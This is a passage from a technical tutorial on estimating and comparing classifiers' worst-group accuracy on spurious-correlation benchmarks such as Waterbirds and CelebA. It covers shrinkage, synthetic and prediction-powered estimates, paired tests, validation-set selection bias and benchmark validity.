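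Herlihy and colleagues checked additivity with F-tests, which compare the fit of a regression with and without interaction terms. On 4,282 speech snippets, the tests supported an interaction between race and gender. Because snippets from the same person are similar, they also averaged the snippets for each of the 105 speakers, and the evidence for an interaction disappeared. They conclude that the data can't show whether race and gender interact. A test that finds no interaction in small groups is therefore weak support for an additive model.

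### SureMap and several clients testing one model

Khodak, Mackey and colleagues (2024), in *SureMap*, put the additive pattern into a prior, which is an assumption about the true scores made before seeing the data. With sex and age as the attributes, the prior for a group's true score is

default value + common effect + effect of its sex + effect of its age + effect of the group alone.

Each effect is a random draw from a normal distribution centred on zero. The method estimates one variance for each kind of effect, so it needs four variances for two attributes and eight for three. If the variance for sex is large, a poor result for young women lowers the estimate for older women too. If the variance for single groups is large, each group's estimate stays close to its raw score.

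To choose the variances, SureMap uses Stein's unbiased risk estimate, a formula for the expected squared error that doesn't require the true scores. For this method it amounts to minimizing

(distance moved from the raw scores)² − 2 × (total amount of shrinkage),

with distances measured in standard errors. Shrinkage reduces noise, so the formula rewards it, but moving far from the data costs more than it gains. The final estimate is the most probable set of true scores given the data and the chosen variances.

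Khodak and colleagues found that SureMap was significantly more accurate than structured regression and simpler shrinkage on the diabetes data and on a census task, again with the largest gains in small groups. On a speech task, it performed about as well as simple shrinkage. When they removed parts of the prior, they found that most of the benefit came from the common effect and the single-attribute effects, which are the parts that can't represent a shortcut.

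The version for several clients is more promising for spurious correlations. Suppose ten hospitals buy the same model and each tests it on its own patients. SureMap estimates default values from all ten, then shrinks each hospital's scores towards them. The hospitals need to share only their group scores, group sizes and a variance estimate. If the model fails on the same group everywhere, the default value for that group will be low, so a hospital with only 25 such patients will have its score for the group shrunk towards that low value.

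On a tenth of the census data from 50 US states and territories, this version had roughly half the error of raw scores in a typical state, but it did worse than raw scores in two. On 20 sets of speech recordings, it reduced the error by a factor of 2 to 3.5. Adding data from even one other client gave better results than any method that used a single client's data.

This version assumes the group is hard for the same reason at every client. If one hospital photographs its malignant lesions with a ruler in view and the others don't, the other hospitals' results will hide that hospital's problem. To check the assumption, the evaluator can predict each client's score on the group from the other clients alone and compare it with the raw score, starting with the clients that have the most examples. Khodak and colleagues warn that SureMap is biased towards smaller disparities, which could make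 a model look fairer than it is.

### Synthetic test examples

van Breugel and colleagues fill small groups with generated examples. Their method, 3S, has three steps:

1. Train a generator on the real test set. They mostly used CTGAN, which produces rows of tabular data.
2. Generate new examples of the small group until it is as large as the largest group.
3. Score the classifier on them.

Training several generators from different starting points gives several scores, and the interval is their average plus or minus two standard deviations. Each generator is meant to learn from the whole test set how features relate to each other, so it needs the small group only to learn how that group differs.

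They compared the results with an *oracle*, a large set of real data held out to stand in for the truth. The table shows average errors for one classifier on census data divided into five racial groups. In this experiment, the generator learned from the classifier's training data, which was larger. The counts are approximate.

| Share of data | Real test examples | Error using real examples | Error using synthetic examples |
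|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 1,800 | 1.2 points | 7.4 points |
| 9% | 190 | 2.6 points | 3.4 points |
| 3% | 60 | 4.5 points | 2.6 points |
| 1% | 20 | 6.5 points | 0.8 points |
| 1% | 20 | 7.7 points | 2.2 points |

Synthetic examples were better than real ones only in the three smallest groups, where they cut the error considerably. For combinations of attributes, van Breugel and colleagues report an average error of 11.9 for synthetic data and 20.3 for real data. If these are percentage points, sampling error alone cannot explain the figure for real data. They left out combinations with fewer than 100 examples, and with 100 examples sampling error would average at most 4 points. The size of this improvement is therefore hard to interpret.

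The choice of generator also matters. With CTGAN trained on the test set, the error for the 9% group was 17.6 points, whereas about 190 real examples would have given a standard error below 4 points. Two other generators were off by 16 to 38 points across the five groups. CTGAN had scored well on an overall measure of similarity between synthetic and real data, but that measure depends mostly on the largest group.

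When the training data contains a spurious correlation, the generator may fail on the same groups as the classifier. A generator trained on thousands of ducks on water and 25 on land may produce "ducks on land" with the posture of swimming ducks, or birds that look partly like landbirds. The classifier's accuracy on such images could be much higher or much lower than on real ones. The risk is greatest when both models were trained on the same data, as in the experiment in the table. An ensemble of generators won't reveal the problem, because all of them learned the same correlation.

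The evaluator should have people label a sample of the synthetic examples without seeing the intended labels, and discard the generator if the two sets of labels often disagree. The 25 real examples also provide a rough check. Their interval is 52% to 86%, so a synthetic score of 90% would be hard to believe, but a score of 80% would pass even if it were wrong. The method is too imprecise for groups with fewer than 10 examples, where its intervals were 10 to 20 points wide. Van Breugel and colleagues advise collecting more data for those groups.

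### Combining a few labels with many predictions

Sometimes the group has plenty of examples and only the labels are scarce. Suppose a hospital has 25 labelled X-rays and 2,000 unlabelled ones. *Prediction-powered inference* uses a second model to predict, for every X-ray, the chance F that the classifier is right. Let Y be 1 if the classifier really is right and 0 if not. The estimate is

average of F on the unlabelled examples + average of (Y − F) on the labelled ones.

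If F averages 85% on the unlabelled X-rays and 84% on the labelled ones, where the classifier's true score is 72%, the estimate is 85% + (72% − 84%) = 73%. The labelled examples correct for the second model's 12-point overestimate.

The evaluator can also multiply F by a weight λ in both places. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any weight fixed in advance, even if the predictions are bad. With the best weight and a very large unlabelled set, the variance is 1 − ρ² times that of the labels alone, where ρ is the correlation between F and Y. At ρ = 0.5, 25 labels then give as precise an estimate as 33 would alone, and at ρ = 0.8, as precise as 69 would. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) uses this relationship to give formulas for how many labels to plan for.

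With so few labels, choosing the weight from the same data can increase the error. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) derived the exact error in *No Free Lunch* and showed that, for normally distributed data, tuning the weight helps only if ρ exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.21 for 25 labels. With cross-fitting, where each half of the labels sets the weight for the other half, ρ has to exceed about 0.31. Without this splitting, 95% intervals from 20 labels contained the true value only 87% of the time on a protein dataset, even though ρ was 0.81. Training the second model on the labelled examples causes a similar problem. In a simulation with 200 labels, *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) reports 87.1% coverage without splitting and 94.0% with it.

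A shortcut can make the classifier's own confidence, an obvious choice for F, useless in the worst group. The classifier may be most confident and most often wrong on the images with the strongest land background, which would make ρ negative. The correction should also come from labelled examples *in the group*. If the second model is accurate on average over all hospitals, a correction from all of them would be zero and leave the estimate at 85%. Stratified versions divide the data and tune the weight separately in each part. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) reports that this reduces variance substantially when prediction quality differs between parts.

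All these estimators assume that the labelled examples were drawn at random from the same population as the unlabelled ones. Comparing the average of F on the two sets is a quick check. Here the averages are 84% and 85%, which gives no sign of a problem.

Groups defined by their label, such as waterbirds on land, are harder because nobody knows which unlabelled land photographs show waterbirds. The evaluator can estimate the classifier's accuracy on this group by dividing the share of land photographs that show a correctly classified waterbird by the share that show any waterbird. At the Waterbirds training proportions, however, only 1.6% of land photographs show a waterbird, so labelling 1,000 randomly chosen land photographs would find about 16.

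Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data*, infer the missing labels from the scores of several classifiers. Their method models how these scores are distributed for each label, estimates the probability of each label for every unlabelled example, and evaluates the classifiers against labels drawn from those probabilities. With 20 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled examples, it estimated accuracy to within 1.5 points on average over five tasks, including CivilComments. Compared with using labelled examples alone, its error on hospital records was 5.3 times lower for subgroups defined by sex, 2.6 times lower for those defined by race and 2.4 times lower for those defined by age.

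These gains are striking, but the method relies on a given set of scores implying the same label probabilities in every group. Suppose it had only the invented classifier's yes-or-no answers and learned the overall probabilities perfectly. At the training proportions, 94% of the images the classifier calls waterbirds are waterbirds, but over land only 49% are. Applying the overall probabilities to the land photographs would give an estimated accuracy of 47% on waterbirds on land, when the true figure is 60%. The subgroups in the hospital experiment weren't divided by label, so its results don't rule out errors like this. The evaluator can check for them by comparing the inferred labels with the real ones in each group, which again requires some labelled examples from the worst group.

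### Choosing which examples to label

If there is money for more labels, active sampling directs them to the examples that will reduce the error most. Each example gets a probability π of being chosen for labelling, which is higher when F is likely to be wrong. The estimate is the average over all examples of

F + (Y − F)/π if someone labels the example, and F if nobody does.

Dividing by π makes up for the examples that were skipped, so the estimate is unbiased whatever probabilities the evaluator picks. The best probabilities are proportional to the typical size of Y − F, much as in Neyman allocation. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) extends this approach to quantities that depend on two groups, such as the gap between their accuracies. It covers choosing which examples to label all at once or in stages.

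For waterbirds on land, the evaluator could label every land photograph that some model flags as a possible waterbird, and a random 5% of the others. Each waterbird found in that 5% sample then counts as 20, so three would represent 60. The estimate is still right on average, but a single label can change it a lot, and an interval computed from a sample that happened to contain no waterbirds would be far too narrow.

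The main risk with a shortcut is that a model relying on the background will be confident about exactly the images it gets wrong. Setting a minimum for π, the probability of selecting an image for labeling, limits this risk but wastes some labels. A reasonable minimum is 10%, for example. The evaluator should also check how much of the final estimate comes from the few examples with the largest weights.

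### Reporting that there is no conclusion

Often none of these methods gives a convincing result for the worst group, and the evaluator should say so. Herlihy and colleagues detected no differences between groups in false negatives on the diabetes data, but because the intervals were so wide, they attribute this to small samples rather than equal performance. A report on the group of 25 could read: "The model classified 18 of 25 examples correctly (72%, 95% interval 52% to 86%). Twenty-five examples are too few to tell whether it meets the 80% requirement on this group."

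Sometimes 25 examples are enough to make a decision. If the requirement were 90%, the interval would be enough to reject the model. Approving a model is much harder. The model would have to get all 25 right to show at the usual 5% level that its accuracy is above 85%, and a model with a true accuracy of 95% does that only 28% of the time.

Evaluators who report a shrunken, synthetic or prediction-powered estimate should give the raw score beside it, state the estimate's assumption, and use the raw count to calculate worst-group accuracy. If the model gets 18 of 25 examples right in the small group, the one-sided 95% lower bound on its accuracy there is about 54%. The lower bound on worst-group accuracy can't be higher than that, however well the model does on the other groups. If that is too low to be useful, the evaluator can add a second bound that covers only the larger groups and name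 the group it leaves out.

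## Comparing and selecting models by worst-group accuracy

If one training method scores 88% on its worst group and another scores 90%, the gap could come from the choice of test images or random seeds. Researchers usually measure only the variation between seeds, although the variation due to test images is often larger on small groups.

### What the figure after a score covers

The margin of error printed beside a score can reflect either the limited number of test images or the variation between training runs. Sagawa and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 88.9% for group DRO on CelebA, with a binomial standard error of 2.3 points from the test images. *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (Wei, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2023) reports 88.21% ± 0.17 for the same method, where the 0.17 comes from five training runs. The smaller figure doesn't make the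 second result more precise, because it leaves out the error from the test images. If blond men are the worst group, their 180 test images give any one of those runs a standard error of about 2.4 points.

Five accuracies measured on the same 180 examples are either identical or have a standard deviation of at least 0.22 points. The standard deviation here is 0.17, so another group probably had the lowest accuracy in at least one run.

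To combine the two sources of noise, let h be the share of training runs that classify a given test image correctly. If a method's score is averaged over k seeds and n images, its standard error is

√(variance of h across the images / n + s²/k),

where s is the standard deviation of the scores across seeds on that test set. The spread across seeds supplies only the s²/k term.

Suppose every run gets the same 153 of the 180 blond men right and the same 9 wrong, and has an independent 50% chance of getting each of the other 18 right. The method's accuracy is 90%. The variance of h is 0.065, so the test images contribute a standard error of 1.9 points. The scores have a standard deviation of about 1.2 points between seeds, which contributes 1.2/√5 = 0.5 points with five seeds. The total standard error is 2.0 points, compared with 2.2 for a single run. Training a hundred more models would reduce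 it only to 1.9.

Running more seeds is more useful when a method's results vary widely between seeds. Yang and colleagues got 69.1% for ERM on Waterbirds, with a standard deviation of 4.7 points over three seeds. Training variation alone therefore gives the average a standard error of 2.7 points, while the limited size of a 642-image group adds at most 1.8 points, so more seeds would help here.

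A report should give the standard deviation across seeds and the standard error from the test images separately, for example: "90.0% averaged over five seeds; standard deviation across seeds 1.2 points; standard error from the 180 test images 1.9 points."

### Testing both models on the same images

Suppose an evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference between true accuracies of 88% and 90% on one group, at the usual 5% level. The difference then has to be 1.96 + 0.842 = 2.80 standard errors. If each model gets its own sample of n examples, the variances add up, and

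n = 2.80² × (0.88 × 0.12 + 0.90 × 0.10) / 0.02²,

which is about 3,800 examples for each model.

Testing both models on the same examples takes far fewer, because an example that both get right or both get wrong adds nothing to the difference. Give each example +1 if only the new model gets it right, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 otherwise. The average of these scores is the difference in accuracy, d. If the models differ in correctness on a share u of the examples, the variance of the scores is u − d², so

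n = 2.80² × (u − d²) / d².

| Share of examples on which only one model is right | Examples needed to tell 88% from 90% |
|---|---|
| 2% | about 400 |
| 6% | about 1,200 |
| 10% | about 2,000 |
| 19.6% | about 3,800 |

The last row assumes that the two models' errors are unrelated (0.88 × 0.10 + 0.12 × 0.90), in which case pairing gains nothing. Two networks that start from the same pretrained weights usually share many of their mistakes, so 6% is a reasonable planning figure, but it remains an assumption until someone counts the actual disagreements.

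At 6%, a Waterbirds group of 642 images gives an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 2.7 points. With CelebA's 180 blond men, the gap must be about 5.1 points for the same chance of detection.

### McNemar's test

McNemar's test uses only the examples on which one model is right and the other is wrong. If the models are equally accurate, each of these examples is equally likely to favour either one, like a coin toss. Suppose two models have these results on 642 waterbirds on land:

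| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 555 | 10 |
| Old model wrong | 30 | 47 |

The old model scores 88.0% and the new one 91.1%. On 40 images only one of the two models is correct, and on 30 of those it is the new one. Forty fair coin flips would split at least this unevenly about 0.2% of the time, so this is strong evidence that the new model is better on this group. A test that treated the two scores as coming from separate samples would give a p-value of about 7% and miss the difference.

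The size of the gain also needs a confidence interval. The standard error of the difference is √(40 − 20²/642)/642, or 0.98 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 1.2 to 5.0 points.

For McNemar's test to find a significant difference between two single models at the 5% level, the new model also has to classify at least six more images in the group correctly. Five disagreements that all favour the new model give a p-value of 6.25%, and six give 3.1%. Six images are 0.9 points on a Waterbirds group of 642 and 3.3 points on CelebA's 180 blond men.

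For methods trained with several seeds, the evaluator can compute the share of each method's runs that classify each image correctly, subtract one method's share from the other's, and divide the standard deviation of these differences by √n. The evaluator then has to add the variance from seeds, s²/k for each method, to the square of the result. A paired t-test across training runs does not account for the uncertainty from sampling test images, however small its p-value.

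### When the two models have different worst groups

McNemar's test compares two models on one group, but the models' lowest scores may come from different groups. Suppose the old model's worst group is waterbirds on land, where it classifies 88% of 642 images correctly, and the new model's is landbirds on water, where it classifies 90% of 2,255 correctly. The two scores come from different images, so pairing can't reduce the noise in their difference. The standard error of the 2-point gap is 1.4 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

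The *paired bootstrap* can handle this case without anyone deciding in advance which group matters:

1. Within each group, draw as many images as the group has, with replacement, and keep both models' answers for every image drawn.
2. Compute all the group accuracies for both models, take each model's lowest, and subtract.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

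When there are several seeds, each bootstrap repetition should also resample the seeds for each method. With only three seeds, resampling them understates the noise from training. The bootstrap also keeps the downward bias that comes from taking the minimum over groups, so the interval is only approximate if several groups are nearly tied.

A stricter test avoids the bias. The new model has higher worst-group accuracy if the old model's accuracy on some group is lower than the new model's accuracy on every group. The evaluator picks a group, such as waterbirds on land, and compares the old model's accuracy there with the new model's accuracy on each of the four groups. If the evaluator chose the group before testing, each comparison can use the ordinary 5% significance level, because all four must be significant. If they chose it because the old model scored lowest there, they should divide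 the 5% by the number of groups.

Printing the paired difference for every group usually helps as well. In the example, the new model may have gained 5 points on waterbirds on land and lost 3 on landbirds on water, which a 2-point gain in the minimum would not show.

### Which published gains exceed the margin

In *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) propose SCER, which penalizes a network for separating images of the same class by their background. In *Let Samples Speak*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) propose NSF, which finds likely minority examples by their distance from the centre of their class. Garg and colleagues published the neural classification tree (NCT) in 2026.

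The table compares each method with selected earlier ones. The image counts and verdicts are new calculations from the papers' published scores. They assume that the worst group is blond men on CelebA (180 images) and one of the two waterbird groups on Waterbirds (642 images). For two models near 90% that disagree on 6% of the images, the 95% margin of error on the difference in their accuracy is about 3.6 points on CelebA and 1.9 on Waterbirds. If their errors are unrelated, the margins are about 6.2 and 3.3 points, and somewhat larger at lower accuracies.

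| Source | Comparison | Test set | Worst-group accuracy | Gain in images | Beyond the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | SCER over PDE | Waterbirds | 90.3% to 91.2% | 6 | No |
| Park and colleagues | SCER over ElRep | CelebA | 91.4% to 91.4% | 0 | No |
| Li and colleagues | NSF over AFR | Waterbirds | 90.4% to 91.1% | 5 | No |
| Li and colleagues | NSF over AFR | CelebA | 82.0% to 84.3% | 4 | No |
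| Li and colleagues | NSF over ERM | CelebA | 47.2% to 84.3% | 67 | Yes |
| Garg and colleagues | NCT over ExMap | CelebA | 84.4% to 86.1% | 3 | No |
| Garg and colleagues | NCT over JTT | CelebA | 81.1% to 86.1% | 9 | Only if the models share most errors |
| Garg and colleagues | NCT over GEORGE | Waterbirds | 76.2% to 88.0% | 76 | Yes |
| Garg and colleagues | ExMap over NCT | Waterbirds | 88.0% to 92.5% | 29 | Yes |

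The large gains over ERM and weak earlier methods are too large to be sampling error. The small gains over the strongest competitor, which determine which method a paper calls the best, are mostly differences of a handful of images. New methods can also trail by more than sampling error would easily explain. Garg and colleagues describe NCT as competitive with ExMap on Waterbirds, but it trails by 4.5 points.

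Across seeds, SCER's scores on Waterbirds have a spread of 0.2 points and PDE's have a spread of 0.3, so a gain of 0.9 points would probably hold if the models were retrained and evaluated on the same test images. These figures don't show whether it would hold on new test images.

Whether a gain exceeds the margin depends partly on which group was the worst, and the tables don't show this. SCER's spread of 0.1 on CelebA is hard to get from a group of 180 images, where each image changes accuracy by about 0.6 points, so a larger group may have been the lowest in some runs. If the worst group for both methods were blond women, with 2,480 test images, the margin at 6% disagreement would be about 1 point, and the CelebA gains of 2.3 and 1.7 points would exceed it. On Waterbirds, the gains of 0.9 and 0.7 points would be smaller than the margin even if the worst group were one of the landbird groups,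 with 2,255 images.

Copied baselines are a bigger problem. Park and colleagues take their Waterbirds and CelebA baselines from three earlier papers, and Garg and colleagues also copy theirs for these datasets. Group DRO scores 78.6% on Waterbirds in Park and colleagues' table, 90.7% in Garg and colleagues' and 91.4% in Li and colleagues'. A 12-point difference in the same baseline is larger than most of the gains over strong methods, and no statistical test corrects for it. Park and colleagues do separately compare SCER with an early-stopped version of group DRO, which they call the most competitive.

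Paired comparisons would settle many of these cases, but they require each model's prediction on each test image. A file of these predictions, with one row per image and one column per seed, takes little space and would let anyone compare the model with a later method using McNemar's test or the paired bootstrap.

### Validation sets

Researchers use the validation set to choose which version of each method to test. This choice can matter more than the choice of method. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) trained networks without early stopping. When they sampled the classes equally often, worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments collapsed as training continued, probably because the networks repeatedly saw the few minority examples in the smaller class. Well-tuned early stopping seemed to prevent most of the collapse.

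Early stopping works only if validation accuracy distinguishes good checkpoints from bad ones. Sagawa and colleagues warn that a skewed validation set makes tuning noisier. For example, with the training proportions, the Waterbirds validation set would have about 13 waterbirds on land instead of 133, and a checkpoint with a true accuracy of 90% on this group would get all 13 right a quarter of the time. Among 20 such checkpoints, about five would have perfect scores, and the choice between them would be arbitrary.

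Balancing the validation set makes it less realistic. Waterbirds has more than twice as many waterbirds on land for validation as for training (133 against 56). Someone with that many labelled minority examples might prefer to train on them. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, retraining a network's last layer on validation data gave 92.0% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, compared with 90.7% for training data. Comparisons should therefore state which methods use the validation set's group labels, and whether for tuning or training.

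### How much the best checkpoint flatters itself

Even with 133 images, the best validation score is too high. Suppose 20 checkpoints are all 90% accurate on the group and make independent errors. Each measured score has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/133) = 2.6 points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.87, so the best checkpoint's score will be too high by about

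1.87 × 2.6 = 4.9 points

on average. Exact binomial probabilities give 4.5 points, because scores near 100% have less room to rise. The evaluator would report nearly 95% for a model that gets 90%.

Real checkpoints are rarely independent. Checkpoints from one training run share most of their errors, so an unusually hard set of images lowers all their scores together without changing which is best. If the errors of any two checkpoints have correlation r, the optimism shrinks by a factor of √(1 − r). For equally good checkpoints, 1 − r is the share of images on which exactly one of the two is correct, divided by 2p(1 − p). The optimism would be about 2.8 points if this share were 6%, and about 1.6 points if it were 2%.

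A separate test set removes this bias from the final score, but a noisy validation set still leads people to pick worse checkpoints. Comparing methods by their scores on a noisy validation set also favours those with more settings to try. Sagawa and colleagues restricted their search over one of group DRO's extra settings so that the method wouldn't get more tuning than its competitors. Yang and colleagues gave every method 16 random trials, then retrained the best configuration with three seeds.

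Garg and colleagues allow for noise in their stopping rule. They keep deepening their tree as long as its lowest validation accuracy over inferred groups is no more than 1.96 standard errors below the best so far. If the best score is 90% on 133 images, the tolerance is 5.1 points. The rule prevents a small chance drop from ending training early, but it can also allow training to continue after a real decline of a few points.

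Selecting by a less extreme score can also reduce the noise. Wei and colleagues define a family of scores, each of which is the lowest average accuracy over all mixes of the groups within a chosen distance of a reference mix. When the reference mix weights all groups equally, a distance of zero gives the plain average over groups, and a large enough distance gives worst-group accuracy. For ERM on CelebA, the spread over five runs was 1.6 points for the plain average, 4.0 at an intermediate distance and 5.3 for the worst group. An intermediate score may therefore be a steadier basis for choosing checkpoints, although it gives some weight to groups doing well.

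### Selecting without group labels

Validation sets often lack labels for the spurious attribute. Yang and colleagues studied this case in SubpopBench, the benchmark for which they trained their 10,000 models. They compared early-stopping rules with an oracle that picks the checkpoint with the best worst-group accuracy. The table gives each rule's average loss in test worst-group accuracy.

| Quantity to maximize on the validation set | CelebA | CheXpert | CivilComments | Average over six datasets |
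|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the worst class | 5.0 points | 0.4 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Average of the class accuracies | 4.4 | 1.3 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| AUROC | 12.2 | 10.4 | 8.2 | 8.4 |
| Overall accuracy | 18.6 | 30.9 | 13.7 | 15.0 |

The worst class is the label with the lowest accuracy, so this rule needs only the ordinary labels. It works because the worst group is often in a rare class that contributes little to overall accuracy. When group labels aren't available, worst-class accuracy or the average of the class accuracies is a better choice than overall accuracy.

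Selecting checkpoints by worst-class accuracy is less reliable when the worst group is a small part of its class. Only 182 of the 3,056 blond people in CelebA's validation set are men, so accuracy on blond hair mostly reflects accuracy on women. The 5.0-point loss on CelebA had a standard deviation of 6.3 points. If the oracle chose checkpoints by their test scores, part of the loss comes from checkpoints that scored well by chance on the 180 test images of blond men.

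The group proportions in the validation set also affect model selection. If a model improves by 5 points on waterbirds on land, its accuracy on all waterbirds rises by 2.5 points in the balanced Waterbirds validation set but by only 0.25 points in one with the training proportions. A balanced validation set helps even a method that never sees the group labels, although someone had to know the groups to balance it. Waterbirds results reported as using "no group labels" therefore probably overstate how well selection would work with a randomly sampled validation set.

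### Using the same test set for years

Researchers have compared methods on the same Waterbirds and CelebA test images since 2019. If they keep the ideas that score well and drop the others, these test sets gradually become validation sets for the whole field, even when each paper uses them only once.

The best-known evidence on reusing test sets is fairly reassuring, but it comes from much larger test sets. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which researchers had reused for years. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, but models that did better on the old images also did better on the new ones, by an even larger margin. If researchers had mainly been fitting the old test images, the newer models should have lost part of their lead. Recht and colleagues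 concluded that accuracy probably fell because the new images were slightly harder.

That result may not carry over to a group as small as CelebA's blond men, which has 180 test images. If 20 independent methods all had a true accuracy of 90% on this group, the highest score would be about 4 points too high by chance, compared with about 0.6 points on a test set of 10,000 images. The error would be smaller for methods that share most of their mistakes, but papers report many more than 20 methods and settings.

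Only new test images can directly check whether methods have adapted to the test set. CelebA has no unused photographs of blond men, but Sagawa and colleagues published the code that generates Waterbirds, so anyone can paste the test birds onto new backgrounds. That would show whether methods have adapted to the old backgrounds, but not whether they have adapted to the birds. The builder of a new benchmark can set aside part of each group, keep its labels private, and score submitted models on it once a year.

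## Checking that the test set detects reliance on the spurious feature

A large test set can establish that a model gets 60% of its worst group right, give or take a point, without showing why. A group can score low because the model relies on the spurious attribute, which is what people usually conclude, but also because the group's examples are harder, its label is rarer in the training data, or its labels contain more mistakes.

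Comparing the groups rules out some of these explanations. Only 23% of the Waterbirds training images show waterbirds, but the rarity of the label can't be the whole cause, because the invented classifier gets 95% of waterbirds right on water and 60% on land. If the builder assigned birds to backgrounds at random, the gap also can't come from the waterbirds on land being harder to recognize. The classifier gets 99% of landbirds right on land and 80% on water, which it wouldn't do if the cause were forests hiding birds better than lakes do. Its accuracy drops when the background doesn't match the label, as it would if the classifier relied on the background.

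This argument doesn't work for natural photographs, because nobody assigned the attribute at random. Blond men in CelebA may have darker or shorter hair than blond women, so a model that didn't use gender could still classify the men less accurately. An evaluator using such photographs therefore needs a control.

### Changing the training data

One control is to retrain the model on data in which the attribute is unrelated to the label, then score it on the same test set. The new training set should have the same size and label ratio as the old one. If the worst group's accuracy barely rises, the correlation wasn't the main cause of that group's errors.

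The comparison is still imperfect, because splitting the Waterbirds training backgrounds evenly would raise the number of waterbirds on land from 56 to about 556, and the extra examples alone could raise accuracy. Putting every bird on plain grey in both training and testing avoids this problem. If accuracy on the birds from the worst group is still 60% on grey, they are hard to recognize on any background.

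A second control is to vary the strength of the correlation in the training data. The test images stay the same, so their difficulty and label errors can't explain a trend in worst-group accuracy. For example, *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* found that worst-group accuracy fell sharply at a correlation of 100%.

Joshi and colleagues made two versions of SpuCoSun with identical scenes but different spurious attributes. The object added to recreational scenes was always a golf ball in one version, and could be a basketball, golf ball or tennis ball in the other. The single object is easier to learn, and ERM's worst-group accuracy was lower on that version (21.9%, compared with 29.3%). With about 251 test images per group, the difference is suggestive but not conclusive.

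Unequal group accuracies are weak evidence of a shortcut by themselves, so it also helps to know how unequal they would be with no usable shortcut. Samuel Bell, Diane Bouchacourt and Levent Sagun built a dataset called Animals vs. Plants for *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, with exactly the same group sizes as Waterbirds. The attribute is whether a photograph comes from Asia or Europe, which a simple classifier on pretrained features could not predict better than chance. ERM's group accuracies still had a standard deviation of 6.5 points, compared with 12.7 on Waterbirds.

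### Matched pairs

Retraining shows how the data affects the models a training method produces. To find out whether a particular model uses the attribute, the evaluator can test it on pairs of examples that differ only in that attribute, such as images of the same bird on land and on water. The bird and the label are the same in both images, so a rare label or an awkward pose can't explain a difference in the model's predictions.

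But pasting a bird onto a different type of background may also change the lighting or leave a visible seam around the bird. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, therefore compared swaps between land and water with swaps to another background of the same type. They tested three models that classify a photograph by matching it with text descriptions, and measured confidence by the margin, which is the difference between the two highest class scores. They found that the background affected the margin. Because they made four composites of each bird, their bootstrap resampled birds and kept each bird's composites together.

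The evaluator can compare accuracy on the two backgrounds the same way they would compare two models tested on the same images. Subtracting the change caused by swapping in another background of the same type leaves an estimate of the background's effect.

In text, the evaluator can pair a comment with a copy that mentions a different identity. Someone has to check each pair, because the swap can change whether the comment is toxic. Good pairs are hard to make for CelebA, because an image editor that changes a face's apparent gender would probably change the hair as well.

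### A case in which the control changes the verdict

Suppose a classifier tells sheep from goats in natural photographs. Most of the training photographs show either a sheep on grass or a goat on rock. The test set has 400 photographs from each of the four groups of animal and background, and the evaluator also pastes every animal onto the other type of background.

| Group | Accuracy on the original photographs | Accuracy with the other background |
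|---|---|---|
| Sheep on grass | 95% | 93% |
| Sheep on rock | 93% | 95% |
| Goats on rock | 92% | 89% |
| Goats on grass | 62% | 64% |

In the first column, accuracy for goats on grass, a minority group, is 30 points below that for goats on rock. The background can't explain most of this gap, although the pattern is typical of a spurious correlation. Moving the goats on grass onto rock raises their accuracy by only 2 points, and moving them onto different grass leaves it at 62%. If the swap to rock changes whether the model is right for 6% of these goats, the 95% interval for its effect runs from about −0.4 to 4.4 points.

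The evaluator then looks at the photographs and finds that 75% of the goats on grass are hornless farm goats, compared with 5% of those on rock. On grass, the model classifies 91% of horned goats and 52% of hornless ones correctly, so its overall accuracy for the group is 62%.

The worst-group accuracy was correct, and the model does fail on these goats. But breaking the link between goats and rock would raise that accuracy by a few points at most, while adding hornless goats to the training data might raise it by many more. If researchers used this test set to compare methods for removing spurious correlations, they would mostly be measuring how well models trained with each method recognize hornless goats.

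### Three requirements for a benchmark

Published benchmarks could have the same fault. Bell and colleagues looked into this because different benchmarks favored different methods. In results taken from Yang and colleagues, the best method on Waterbirds, deep feature reweighting, was the second worst on NICO++, which has photographs of 60 kinds of object in six contexts, such as grass and water. Across all methods, scores on these two benchmarks were negatively correlated, and even the correlation between Waterbirds and CelebA was only mildly positive.

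Small groups may explain much of the NICO++ result. The dataset's 17,483 test images are divided into 360 groups, an average of 49 each. At 35% accuracy, a measurement on 49 images has a standard error of 6.8 points, which is larger than the 5.8-point standard deviation of the methods' scores. The ranking also depends on the setting. In Yang and colleagues' main results, where methods had no group labels, deep feature reweighting had the highest worst-group accuracy on both benchmarks (89.0% and 38.0%).

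Bell and colleagues propose that a benchmark for spurious correlations should meet three requirements:

1. **Ordinary training fails.** ERM should have clearly different accuracies on different groups. They measure this by the standard deviation of its group accuracies.
2. **Methods get different scores.** They use the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods.
3. **Similar benchmarks agree.** Two benchmarks that are difficult for the same reason should rank methods in much the same way.

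Checking the third requirement takes a measure of similarity. A common measure of a spurious correlation is the mutual information between attribute and label, which depends only on how often they occur together. If someone replaced every Waterbirds background with random noise, the recorded attributes and labels would stay the same, and so would their mutual information, but no model could use the background. Bell and colleagues wanted a measure that also reflects how easily a model can learn the attribute and the intended label.

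Their statistic, K, compares two models. One uses ERM, and the other gives each training example a weight inversely proportional to the size of its group, which discourages it from using the shortcut. Then

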